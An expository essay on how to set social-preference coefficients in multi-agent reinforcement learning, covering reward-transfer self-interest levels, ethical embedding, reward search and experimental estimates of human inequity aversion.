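Equal coefficients can represent different preferences. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure the difference. Their method ranks the same outcomes by two reward functions, or by a reward function and a person's preferences, and calculates Kendall's tau between the rankings. Multiplying a function's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the result.

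The method can compare a weight of 0.5 on the other player's payoff with an aversion to inequality, where β = 0.5 for being ahead and α = 0 for being behind, across the four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Outcome for the player | Weight on other's payoff, w = 0.5 | Aversion to being ahead, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4.5 | 3 |
| Player defects, other cooperates | 5 | 2.5 |
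| Player cooperates, other defects | 2.5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1.5 | 1 |

The two rewards rank four of the six possible pairs the same way and two in opposite order, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. One of the reversed pairs is exploiting a cooperator versus mutual cooperation, which is the main comparison in the dilemma.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure by asking 11 practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They chose correctly 65% of the time from the functions alone, and 93% when they also saw how well each function agreed with an expert's ranking. The expert was simulated, with a ranking taken from the true score, so the study doesn't show that people can easily provide a good ranking. It also involved a single agent, and in a game with several agents, two rewards that rank outcomes similarly could still lead to different equilibria.

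Normalising rewards is a simpler remedy, but the designer has to scale the social term and the extrinsic reward separately to make coefficients comparable, because dividing an agent's whole reward by a constant leaves the trade-off between self and others unchanged. If the designer scales each part by how much it varies during training, the trade-off will shift as the agents learn, because that variation will change.

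Normalising also can't remove the effect of the game. The two prisoner's dilemmas discussed earlier have the same payoff range, but the same w can produce different behaviour in them.

Readers could convert many coefficients themselves if papers gave enough detail. Of the ten driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode.

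### What a tuned coefficient explains

When agents with a tuned coefficient cooperate, the experiment shows that the preference, at some strength, is enough to produce cooperation in that game. Explaining why people cooperate also requires evidence that people have the preference at about that strength. A sweep over coefficients can't provide that evidence, because it would select a value that produces cooperation whatever people's actual preferences were.

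In the same prisoner's dilemma, a sweep scored by the players' total payoff would choose a w above 2/3 even if people's actual weight were 0.2. The agents would cooperate because they had more concern for others than people do. Any cooperation among people would need another explanation, such as fear of punishment.

Inequity aversion, social value orientation and the influence reward all raised collective return in Cleanup once researchers had tuned them, so these results give little reason to prefer any one of the three as an account of human behaviour.

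Still, it is useful to know that a preference can produce cooperation at all. Hughes and colleagues showed that inequity aversion can do so even where cooperation takes hundreds of steps. Their agents also cleaned or fined depending on which kind of inequity aversion they had, which a high score alone did not require. Researchers could check whether people with the corresponding preferences do the same, and a mismatch could count against the model.

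### How much better reporting repairs

Publishing the whole sweep takes almost no extra work, because the designer has already trained the agents. If collective return is nearly flat between β = 0.02 and β = 0.2, readers can see that the exact choice matters little and that the best-scoring value may have come out ahead by chance. A narrow peak suggests that the coefficient may fail when conditions change. But the sweep can't show whether the peak would move under another algorithm, because it covers only the conditions tested.

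Selecting on some games and reporting on others is a stronger test. Metoyer's two winning rewards, one from each search method, showed no clear difference on the tasks used to select them. On a new task, one scored 0.46 and the other 0.30. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies systems that use language models to write and revise reward functions, describes a procedure that was developed on four robot tasks and still beat the method it was based on when those tasks were excluded. The paper also reports tests of 30 design choices across nine tasks. Only four of the choices clearly helped, so an improvement may not carry over.

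Testing a social coefficient with new partners may matter as much as testing it in new games. At w = 0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained together cooperate and earn 3 each. If one of them meets a selfish agent, it still cooperates and earns 0 while its partner earns 5. A sweep that pairs agents only with copies of themselves would not reveal this weakness.

New tests reveal only the failures they cover. Metoyer gave agents a free action, unavailable during the search, that triggered the bonus reward without any progress on the task. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.14. A new task also doesn't help if its score doesn't measure what the designer wants. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine simulated humanoids scored well at walking or crawling, but the human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

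Together, these practices can remove most of the overstatement caused by selection and expose some of the overfitting. Normalisation makes coefficients easier to compare when they multiply the same social term, but not when the terms differ. None of the three practices shows what people prefer. A full sweep can turn the explanation into a conditional claim, for instance that inequity aversion produces cooperation if β lies between 0.02 and 0.2. Researchers would then need to measure people's β, in units that match the game, to see whether it falls in that range.

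## Computing the coefficient from the game itself

A designer who only wants agents to cooperate may not need to know what people prefer. A game's payoffs determine how much weight each player must give the others' rewards before cooperation becomes its best choice, so the designer can calculate the coefficient instead of guessing or measuring it. In small games this takes a few lines of algebra. In games like Cleanup, where nobody can write down what every policy earns, researchers estimate the coefficient by training agents, which makes the method somewhat like a sweep over coefficients.

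### Reward transfer and the self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, start from a contract, not a preference. Before the game, each of n players agrees to keep a share s of whatever it earns and to split the rest equally among the others. Player i then receives

$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

When a player signs a contract to give others part of its reward, they have a reason to help it earn more. Unlike a social term, the contract moves real reward between players and leaves the total unchanged. Willis and colleagues see this as an advantage for independent, self-interested agents, which may gain by signing a contract but have no reason to adopt a preference that lowers their own reward.

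A dilemma counts as resolved here when an outcome with the highest total reward is dominant, meaning that each player does best by playing its part in that outcome whatever the others do. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep with the dilemma still resolved.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the other player cooperates, cooperating gives 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3. Defecting gives 5s, because the player keeps a share s of its own 5 and the other player's payoff is 0. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when s ≤ 3/5. If the other player defects, cooperating gives 5(1 − s) and defecting gives 1, so cooperation is at least as good when s ≤ 4/5. Both conditions must hold, so s* = 3/5. At that share, a player facing a cooperator is indifferent, and any smaller share makes cooperation strictly better.

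Dividing a player's whole reward by s doesn't change its choices, and it turns the contract into the familiar weight on the other's payoff:

$$r_i + \frac{1-s}{s}\,r_j, \qquad w=\frac{1-s}{s}=\frac{2/5}{3/5}=\frac{2}{3}$$

This is the weight above which cooperation dominated in the earlier example. Willis and colleagues use a milder prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, where players can keep 3/4 of their reward, which is equivalent to a weight of 1/3. Lowering the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 halves the weight needed for cooperation.

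The answer also depends on what counts as success. Willis and colleagues contrast their measure with Apt and Schäfer's older selfishness level, which requires only that the best outcome for the group be a Nash equilibrium. The two standards agree in the game above. If mutual cooperation pays 4.5 instead of 3, they differ: players can keep 9/10 if mutual cooperation only has to be an equilibrium, but 4/5 if cooperation has to be dominant. The stricter standard guards against players settling on mutual defection, which is still an equilibrium at any share between 4/5 and 9/10.

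Selfish players don't always have a reason to sign the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, it raises each player's earnings from 1 to 3. But in the version of Chicken that Willis and colleagues use, a player who expects the other to cooperate without the contract can earn 4 by defecting, compared with 3 under the contract.

### Units and group size

Like the weight on the other's payoff, the self-interest level stays the same if every payoff is multiplied by ten. Adding a constant k to every payoff doesn't change it either, because a player then receives sk + (1 − s)k = k more in every outcome.

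The invariance holds only if all players' payoffs change together. If one player's payoffs triple, the pair earns 15 in total when that player exploits the other, but only 12 when both cooperate. That player's cooperation no longer benefits the group, so the game is no longer a social dilemma under Willis and colleagues' definition. Their method assumes a common currency that every player values equally, and with artificial agents the designer has to establish one by deciding what a point is worth to each agent.

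Group size affects the two ways of writing the coefficient differently. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, players sit in a circle, and each can either defect to earn 1 or cooperate to give 3 to the next player. The table shows the share each player can keep under equal splitting, the equivalent weight on each other player's payoff, and the share each can keep if players can choose who receives their transfers.

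| Players | Share kept, equal splitting | Equivalent weight per other player | Share kept, chosen recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Under equal splitting, a player in a group of 100 has to give away 97% of its reward, even though the weight on any one other player's payoff is still 1/3, because cooperating costs 1 and gives somebody 3. Most of the transfers are wasted on players whose choices don't affect the giver. If each player instead sends a quarter of its reward to the one player whose cooperation benefits it, everyone can keep 3/4 however large the circle grows. Choosing recipients doesn't help in a game where cooperation benefits all the others equally.

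Willis and colleagues find the best transfers with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. The program maximises the smallest share that any player keeps while ensuring that nobody gains by defecting. This requires one constraint for each player and each combination of the others' choices, or n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ in all for n players. A game with ten players needs 5,120 constraints, and one with 20 needs more than ten million.

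Equal splitting also fails when the group needs its members to do different things. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which total reward is highest if exactly two cooperate. A contract that treats everyone alike cannot determine which player should defect. The players can name the defector in advance and design the transfers around that choice, but then the least self-interested can keep only 3/11 of their own rewards. The same difficulty might arise in games where some agents should clean while others eat.

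### Estimating the level by training

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the self-interest level experimentally for games like Cleanup. They first train selfish agents, beginning with one and adding others until the map is full. They then introduce reward exchange and lower s in steps, continuing to train the same agents. They start with selfish agents because, if these agents become cooperative at some value of s, that is stronger evidence that cooperation is the only stable result there than if they had started out cooperative.

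For each value of s, they trained five groups for 18 million steps and recorded collective reward. Their estimate is the largest s whose result is not statistically worse than the best one, at a significance threshold of 0.1. The table shows mean collective rewards near the estimates for seven agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, versions of the two games described earlier.

| Share kept | Equivalent weight per other agent | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
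|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | not listed |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | not listed | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues place the self-interest level of Commons Harvest between 0.29 and 0.33, and that of Clean Up between 0.25 and 0.29. The Commons Harvest estimate looks secure, because collective reward nearly doubles between one step and the next. The Clean Up estimate depends on the statistical threshold, because the p-value at a share of 0.29 was 0.06. The more usual threshold of 0.05 would have given both games the same range. The rule is also biased toward underestimating how much concern agents need for one another, because the test misses more real differences when there are fewer groups or noisier results.

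This procedure is a sweep scored by collective reward, but it selects the least concern for others that does about as well as the best value. Jaques and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring weight on others' rewards and settled on 0.85 in their versions of the two games. That is well above the 0.4 and 0.5 that were enough here, though the group sizes and learning algorithms also differed.

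The estimate depends on the learning algorithm as well as the game. Willis and colleagues define full cooperation as whatever agents achieve when they all share one team reward. In Commons Harvest, seven agents sharing a reward collected less than a single agent could alone, so the group would have done better if six had done nothing while the seventh picked apples. Agents that coordinated better might have needed a different share.

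In a separate check, Willis and colleagues trained agents that knew the maps but had never met other agents. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated share, although they learned more slowly. The estimate is therefore closer to a safe level than a strict minimum. Agents that kept the estimated share also did better than agents with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions led to reward.

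In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. Under the contract, it still received part of every apple that another agent picked, which would be an eighth at a share of 0.25. If the designer had instead added a weight of 0.5 on others' rewards, the incentives would have been the same, but the cleaner would have ended the game with no apples.

The method can also show that no coefficient is needed. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, and green ones, which give a larger reward split among everyone. Whatever they eat grows back in the same colour. Exchanging rewards didn't help, even though the game looks like a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues concluded that even a selfish agent does best by eating green mushrooms, because the others will later eat the green ones that grow back. When other players weren't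 introduced gradually during training, agents didn't learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. A designer watching those agents might have added a social term, when the problem was that they hadn't learned what was in their own interest.

### Ethical embedding

A self-interest level concerns how much reward others receive. Ethical embedding applies similar reasoning to rules of conduct. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, give a single agent three rewards and combine them with one coefficient:

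$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

$R_0$ is the agent's own reward, $R_N$ is a penalty for breaking a moral rule, and $R_E$ is a bonus for praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if it maximizes both moral rewards, and ethical-optimal if it also earns the most $R_0$ of any ethical policy. The aim is to find the weight on the moral rewards beyond which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight always exists if the agent can behave ethically at all. Every unethical policy falls short of an ethical one on the moral rewards, so a large enough w makes it worse overall. A finite environment has a finite number of deterministic policies, so the largest weight needed for any one of the unethical policies is enough for all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states the same guarantee for a version with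 one moral reward.

Comparing all the policies would take too long, so the algorithm keeps only those that are optimal at some value of w, a set known as the convex hull. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish at another agent, move it aside, or push it to a bin, which takes longer. The convex hull in this example contains three policies.

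| Policy | Own reward | Moral rewards | Combined reward | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 4.67 − 10w | w < 0.24 |
| Harms nobody but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 | 0.24 < w < 0.7 |
| Uses the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w | w > 0.7 |

Any weight above 0.7 works, and an agent trained in this environment learned to use the bin. The threshold depends on the size of the moral rewards. If the designer had doubled both of them, it would have been 0.35 and the agent would have behaved the same way. The calculation replaces a guess about w, but somebody still has to decide which actions deserve a penalty or a bonus, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take those decisions as given.

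Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, extend the method to groups. They first work out an ethical policy for each agent. Then, for each agent in turn, they hold all the others to their ethical policies and calculate the weight that agent needs. They use the largest of these weights as the coefficient for every agent. They look for the smallest sufficient value because too large a weight could make agents neglect their own objectives and learn badly.

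The test used a game where two agents each need ten apples to survive and one of them wins every contested apple. Agents can put apples in a donation box or take them out. An agent that donates loses 1 point of its own reward and receives a moral reward of 0.7 if it has apples to spare. An agent that takes apples when it already has enough receives a moral penalty of 1. With a box that holds five apples, the weaker agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the stronger one 1.6, so both received 2.6. The weight was 2.2 with a one-apple box and 1.9 with a 15-apple box.

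These values would be hard to guess. On the step when an agent donates, it gains 0.7w − 1, which is positive once w exceeds 1.43. The calculated weights are higher, presumably because an agent can't gather on a step when it donates. They also don't rise or fall steadily with the size of the box.

Both agents survived in 40% of simulations without the moral rewards and in every simulation with them. With the rewards, the gap between their apple counts also narrowed as the box grew. But the simulations tested the moral rewards and the weight together, so the survival figures don't show that 2.6 works better than, say, 4.

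The group method needs two conditions. Each agent must have an ethical policy that is best whatever the others do. The weight an agent needs when everyone else behaves ethically must also be enough when they don't. The second condition can easily fail. In the prisoner's dilemma where the reward for mutual cooperation is 4.5, a weight just above 1/9 is enough against a cooperator, but a player facing a defector needs more than 1/4. A calculation that assumed cooperative partners would therefore set the weight too low.

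The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. The donation game has a grid of only 12 squares, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had to group similar states to cut the total from more than five million to 18,432. *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approximate version. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to several values ranked in order of importance, and measures how the amount of computation changes as the number of values grows.

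Multiplying the moral rewards by a single number imposes a deeper restriction. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that a sweep over such weights can only find policies on the convex hull. Suppose one policy gives an agent 10 and its partner 0, a second gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives 4 to each. The third is the only fair one, but no weight w on the partner's reward will select it. At w = 1 it scores 8 and the others score 10, and at any other weight one of the others still scores higher. Ethical embedding avoids this problem because its target is the most ethical behaviour possible, which always lies on the hull. It can therefore find the weight that puts ethics first, but may not find one that produces a particular compromise.

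If ethics should always come first, a designer may not need a coefficient. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also trained agents to maximise moral reward first and their own reward second, and both agents again survived every time. They prefer a weight because agents may come with learning algorithms that the designer doesn't control. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects to using rewards for ethics because this evaluates actions only by their consequences. Her delivery robot infers obligations from its situation, such as a duty to rescue someone drowning, and separate modules make it comply. That design needs no coefficient to weigh deliveries against lives, but a human judge has to teach the robot which duty takes priority when two conflict.

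### Searching for the reward

If a designer can simulate a game but not solve it, a program can search for a suitable reward. The program proposes a reward, trains agents with it, scores the result and tries again. Such searches can adjust far more than one coefficient.

Willis and colleagues mention work from 2019 in which researchers used a genetic algorithm to optimise a neural network that produces the added reward. A genetic algorithm keeps the best-performing candidates and varies them to make new ones. Because the network replaces the fixed formula for the social term, the result is a set of network weights, with no single w to compare with 2/3.

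*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) lets each agent give others part of its own reward and learn how much to give from how the transfers change the others' learning. According to Willis and colleagues (2023), this raises the giver's overall reward. The aim is therefore individual gain, and the group benefits only if the agents find transfers that also serve one another. Willis and colleagues consider transfers for particular actions burdensome because an agent has to decide how much to give in every situation, whereas their contract fixes one share in advance.

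In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model write the added reward as a short program. They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare soup together and both receive 20 points for each delivery. The model wrote four programs, was given the results of agents trained with them, and wrote four more. They chose between programs using only the points from deliveries, so large bonuses alone couldn't get a program chosen.

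| Kitchen layout | Deliveries only | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains were largest where agents had to pass ingredients or avoid blocking each other. For Coordination Ring, the paper reports a starting rate of 0.15 deliveries per episode, but a score of 13 points, at 20 points per soup, would be 0.65. The higher figure also matches the paper's statement that deliveries rose nearly twelvefold, to 7.65. Picking the best of several programs somewhat exaggerates the chosen program's advantage, and the reported variation is between episodes, not between repeated training runs. Selection alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as the one in Coordination Ring.

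However, these results provide little evidence about social dilemmas, because both cooks always receive the same points and neither can gain at the other's expense. The added rewards only help them learn. The method also keeps a coefficient, a fixed number that multiplies the program's output before training. If agents had separate rewards, the designer would have to choose whose total the search should maximise.

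### What the designer still has to decide

The same choice underlies the self-interest level. Willis and colleagues maximise the sum of rewards, but note that a designer could follow the philosopher John Rawls and maximise the reward of the worst-off player. The prisoner's dilemma then no longer meets their definition of a social dilemma, because a player who cooperates with a defector lowers the worst payoff from 1 to 0. A designer with that goal can't use 3/5, even though the payoffs are the same.

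A minimum also leaves no room for error in the payoffs. A designer who calculates that w must exceed 2/3 might set it to 0.7. If the temptation payoff is really 5.5 instead of 5, cooperation dominates only above 0.83, and the agents will again gain by exploiting a cooperator. This is more of a problem in a fishery or a market, where the payoffs are estimates, than in a simulation, where the designer knows the rewards exactly. A designer working from estimates should calculate the threshold for a range of plausible payoffs and choose a coefficient above the highest threshold.

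If an engineer can state the goal and simulate the game, these methods give a better reason to choose a coefficient than that it scored best. They can't help someone who wants agents to weigh other people's interests as people do. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 imply a weight of 2/3 whether the players are generous or spiteful, so we have to observe people to find out how much they care about one another.

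## Measuring the coefficient in economic experiments

Economists measure how much people care about one another by offering them choices with real money at stake. Someone who gives up £8 so that a stranger won't be left with nothing shows something about how much they mind being ahead. Most of these studies estimate α and β, the two coefficients of the inequity aversion model. There are now enough estimates to compare with the values designers found by tuning.

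### How a choice reveals α and β

Researchers measure α with the ultimatum game, in which a responder accepts or refuses a proposer's split. If the responder refuses, both players get nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

Let the sum be 1 and the offer be a share s below one half. If the responder accepts, they get s, the proposer keeps 1 − s, and the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing is worth 0. For a responder who is indifferent between the two,

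$$\alpha = \frac{s}{1-2s}$$

Someone indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of 1/4 has an α of 0.5. If the point of indifference is 1/3, α is 1, and if it is 4/9, α is 4. The coefficient rises steeply as the offer nears one half because the gap between the two players' shares is then so small that only a very strong dislike of it could justify giving up the money.

The ordinary dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say, provides little information about β. Giving away £1 narrows the gap between the players by £2, so it is worthwhile only if β exceeds 0.5. According to the model, dictators should either keep everything or split the money equally, so their choice shows only whether their β is above or below 0.5.

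Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, solved this problem with a modified game. The dictator chooses between keeping £20 while the other player gets nothing, and a payment of x to each of them. The dictator makes this choice 21 times, with x rising from £0 to £20. For a total of P, keeping everything is worth P − βP, and the equal payment is worth x because it leaves no gap. The point of indifference gives

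$$\beta = 1-\frac{x}{P}$$

A dictator who is indifferent at £12 each would give up £8 to remove a gap of £20, so β is 0.4.

### What the experiments found

Fehr and Schmidt calibrated their 1999 model to the results of earlier ultimatum experiments. They assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4, which gives an average of 0.85. They also assumed that 30% have a β of 0, 30% have 0.25 and 40% have 0.6, which gives an average of 0.315.

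Fehr and Schmidt inferred β from proposers' offers. Blanco and colleagues point out that these offers are weak evidence, because a selfish proposer may offer half simply to avoid a refusal. Fehr and Schmidt also had no data on the same people in both roles, so they had to assume a relationship between the two coefficients, namely that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind.

Blanco and colleagues measured both coefficients in the same people. They recruited 72 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London, and dropped 11 whose answers switched back and forth. The remaining 61 had a mean α of 1.18 and mean β of 0.47. In *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools* (2015), Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter repeated the measurements with 717 people: students in Nottingham and Izmir, and American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid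 tasks.

| | Fehr and Schmidt | Blanco and colleagues | Nottingham | Izmir | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α below 0.4 | 30% | 31% | 54% | 59% | 46% |
| α from 0.4 to 0.92 | 30% | 33% | 18% | 12% | 17% |
| α from 0.92 to 4.5 | 30% | 23% | 21% | 5% | 20% |
| α of 4.5 or more | 10% | 13% | 7% | 24% | 17% |
| Mean α | 0.85 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| β below 0.235 | 30% | 29% | 21% | 16% | 20% |
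| β from 0.235 to 0.5 | 30% | 15% | 25% | 11% | 19% |
| β of 0.5 or more | 40% | 56% | 54% | 73% | 61% |
| Mean β | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The mean α of 1.18 depends heavily on an arbitrary cap. Eight of the 61 people in the London experiment refused every offer below an equal split, which shows only that their α was at least 4.5. Blanco and colleagues assigned them exactly 4.5, and those eight people account for half of the mean. If they had been assigned 10 instead, the mean would have been 1.90. This doesn't affect the paper's statistical tests, which use only the order of the values, but it matters to a designer who sets an agent's α to 1.18. The median, 0.61, doesn't depend on the cap.

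Beranek and colleagues also found little support for the assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead. In each of their three groups, more than half of the participants had an α below their β. The Izmir figures may be less reliable, because only 45% of the students there gave answers consistent enough to use.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. They gave more weight to precise estimates and accounted for many estimates coming from the same study. The mean α was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The mean β was 0.331, with a 95% interval from 0.266 to 0.396.

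These intervals show uncertainty about the average, not how much people differ. The estimates vary widely. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, and the unweighted median was only 0.12. A negative α means people who are behind still like to see the other person gain. Sampling error explains almost none of this variation. About 42% of it is between estimates within the same study, and 58% is between studies.

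Nunnari and Pozzi could not conclude that α is larger than β. When they corrected for possible publication bias, α fell to 0.34 and β rose to 0.40, though they did not find compelling evidence of such bias. The averages have changed little since an earlier version of the analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), which used only 26 articles and gave 0.426 for α and 0.290 for β. In 2024, Nunnari's CV listed the longer version as a working paper under revision for the *Economic Journal*.

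### Human and tuned values side by side

Hughes and colleagues chose α = 5 and β = 0.05 after a sweep. Their α is more than ten times the human mean for α, and their β is less than a sixth of the human mean for β. α is larger than β in both the tuned values and the human means, but this agreement is weak evidence that tuning recovered a human trait, because the human data don't firmly establish that order.

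The ratios also overstate how differently someone would behave under the two α values. Solving the ultimatum formula for s shows that a responder refuses offers below α/(1 + 2α). The table shows the results of this rule, and of the matching rule for the modified dictator game, for three pairs of coefficients.

| | α | Refuses offers below | β | Takes an equal payment over £20 from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
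| Nunnari and Pozzi, mean | 0.467 | 24% | 0.331 | £13.38 each |
| Blanco and colleagues, mean | 1.18 | 35% | 0.47 | £10.60 each |
| Hughes and colleagues, tuned | 5 | 45% | 0.05 | £19 each |

An α of 5 describes a responder who refuses almost any unequal split. Such people make up between 7% and 24% of each sample in the earlier table. A β of 0.05 describes a dictator who would give up at most £1 out of £20 to make the payoffs equal. Nearly a fifth of the participants in the London experiment would not give up even that much. Both tuned values therefore fall within the range of human behaviour, though well away from the middle.

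These comparisons don't account for the fading totals of reward that the tuned values multiply. If the total penalty for each apple of lead were ten times β, as in the earlier example, the tuned β would act like 0.5 per apple, which is close to the human estimates. The same conversion would turn the tuned α into 50, about a hundred times the human mean. Without a conversion that fits the game, it is unclear how far a tuned agent is from an average person.

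### Which people, doing what

Much of the variation between estimates depends on the task. Nunnari and Pozzi separated strategic tasks, in which a person's earnings also depend on what others choose, from individual tasks, in which one person decides alone. The average α was about 0.83 in strategic tasks and 0.24 in individual ones. The average β was lower in strategic tasks, at 0.23 compared with 0.37.

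Several explanations are possible. A responder who refuses a low offer may want to punish a greedy proposer, and in the formula that anger appears as dislike of being behind. People may also treat one another as opponents in a strategic game, but feel responsible for a passive partner whose payment they alone decide. Cleanup and Harvest are strategic games, so α = 0.83 and β = 0.23 would be better starting points for a designer than the overall means. Before any conversion of units, the tuned α is still about six times the human value for strategic games, and the tuned β is about a fifth of the human value.

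The population matters too, at least for β. Its average was about 0.48 in samples from Southern Europe (where Nunnari and Pozzi include Turkey) and 0.28 in samples from Northern Europe and the United States. But studies in different countries often differ in other ways. Beranek and colleagues used the same two games everywhere and controlled for age, sex, education and proneness to guilt. With those controls, β was only 0.08 higher among students in Izmir than among those in Nottingham, and the difference was barely significant.

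Nunnari and Pozzi found no clear difference between students and other adults, or between laboratory and online experiments. This suggests that a cheap online sample might be enough for a designer.

Asking people how they feel about unequal payoffs gives different results from observing their choices with real money. Beranek and colleagues asked the same participants to rate their satisfaction with hypothetical divisions of money. In these ratings, 77% to 87% of each group minded being behind at least as much as being ahead, but fewer than half did in the paid choices. Ratings and choices were also only weakly related across people, with a rank correlation of 0.13 for being behind and 0.28 for being ahead, where 1 means both measures rank people in the same order.

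Beranek and colleagues suggest that ratings measure an attitude, while choices measure a willingness to act on it. A social coefficient sets how much of its own reward an agent will give up, so choices with money at stake are closer to what the coefficient represents. This is also a reason to be cautious about the guilt weight that Mehta and Shah took from happiness ratings.

### Measuring an angle

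Social value orientation has its own instrument, the SVO slider measure, which the psychologists Ryan Murphy, Kurt Ackermann and Michel Handgraaf published in 2011. It asks six questions, each offering nine ways to divide points between oneself and a stranger. The options in each question run in a straight line between two of four allocations: 100 for oneself and 50 for the other, 85 each, 50 and 100, or 85 and 15. The researcher averages the six choices and computes

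$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar y-50}{\bar x-50}\right)$$

where $\bar x$ is the average number of points for oneself and $\bar y$ the average for the other person. Taken alone, the allocation of 100 and 50 corresponds to 0°, 85 each to 45°, and 50 and 100 to 90°. Taking 85 and leaving the other person 15 gives −45°, the angle of someone who will pay to get further ahead.

These angles resemble the target angles that McKee and colleagues gave their agents, but the two scales measure from different origins. The slider formula subtracts 50 from both amounts, and the agents' formula does not. An outcome of 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person is therefore 0° on the slider scale and 27° on the agents' scale. The two scales agree when the split is equal, so a designer could use a measured 45° directly but would have to convert most other angles. The slider measure also does not provide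 a value for the penalty weight w, which would remain hand-chosen.

The slider measure also cannot always be converted into a single weight on the other's payoff. Someone who values each of the other person's points at a fixed fraction of their own will always choose one end of the line. Across the six questions, every weight between 0.43 and 1 leads to the same choices and the same angle, about 37°. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation dominates when the weight is above 2/3, so people with this angle could fall on either side of that threshold.

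### Putting a price on guilt

An estimate of β implies the most that someone who is ahead would pay to raise another person's earnings by $1. Paying c dollars narrows the gap by 1 + c dollars, so it is worthwhile if β(1 + c) is greater than c, or equivalently if c is less than β/(1 − β). For the mean β of 0.331, Nunnari and Pozzi calculate this maximum as $0.49.

They also report that people who are behind would pay $0.87 to lower the other person's earnings by $1, but this figure appears to be a mistake. Paying c to take away $1 narrows the gap by only 1 − c, so the most they would pay is α/(1 + α), or $0.32.

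The inequity-aversion coefficients correspond to weights on the other's payoff, the simpler social term. When someone is ahead, a β of 0.331 leads to the same choices as a weight of 0.49. When they are behind, an α of 0.467 leads to the same choices as a weight of −0.32. No single weight can represent the average person in these experiments, because the sign depends on who has more.

Everyday guilt is more about letting someone down than about being ahead of them. Charles Bellemare, Alexander Sebald and Martin Strobel measured this kind of guilt in *Measuring the Willingness to Pay to Avoid Guilt* (2011), using a game of proposals and responses with a large representative sample of the Dutch population. They combined people's choices with their beliefs about what the other player expected, and estimated that responders would pay between €0.40 and €0.80 to avoid letting a proposer down by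 €1.

How much people will pay to avoid guilt is hard to estimate because those who feel guilt easily may also think that others expect more of them. When Bellemare and colleagues ignored this link, their estimate was about twice as high.

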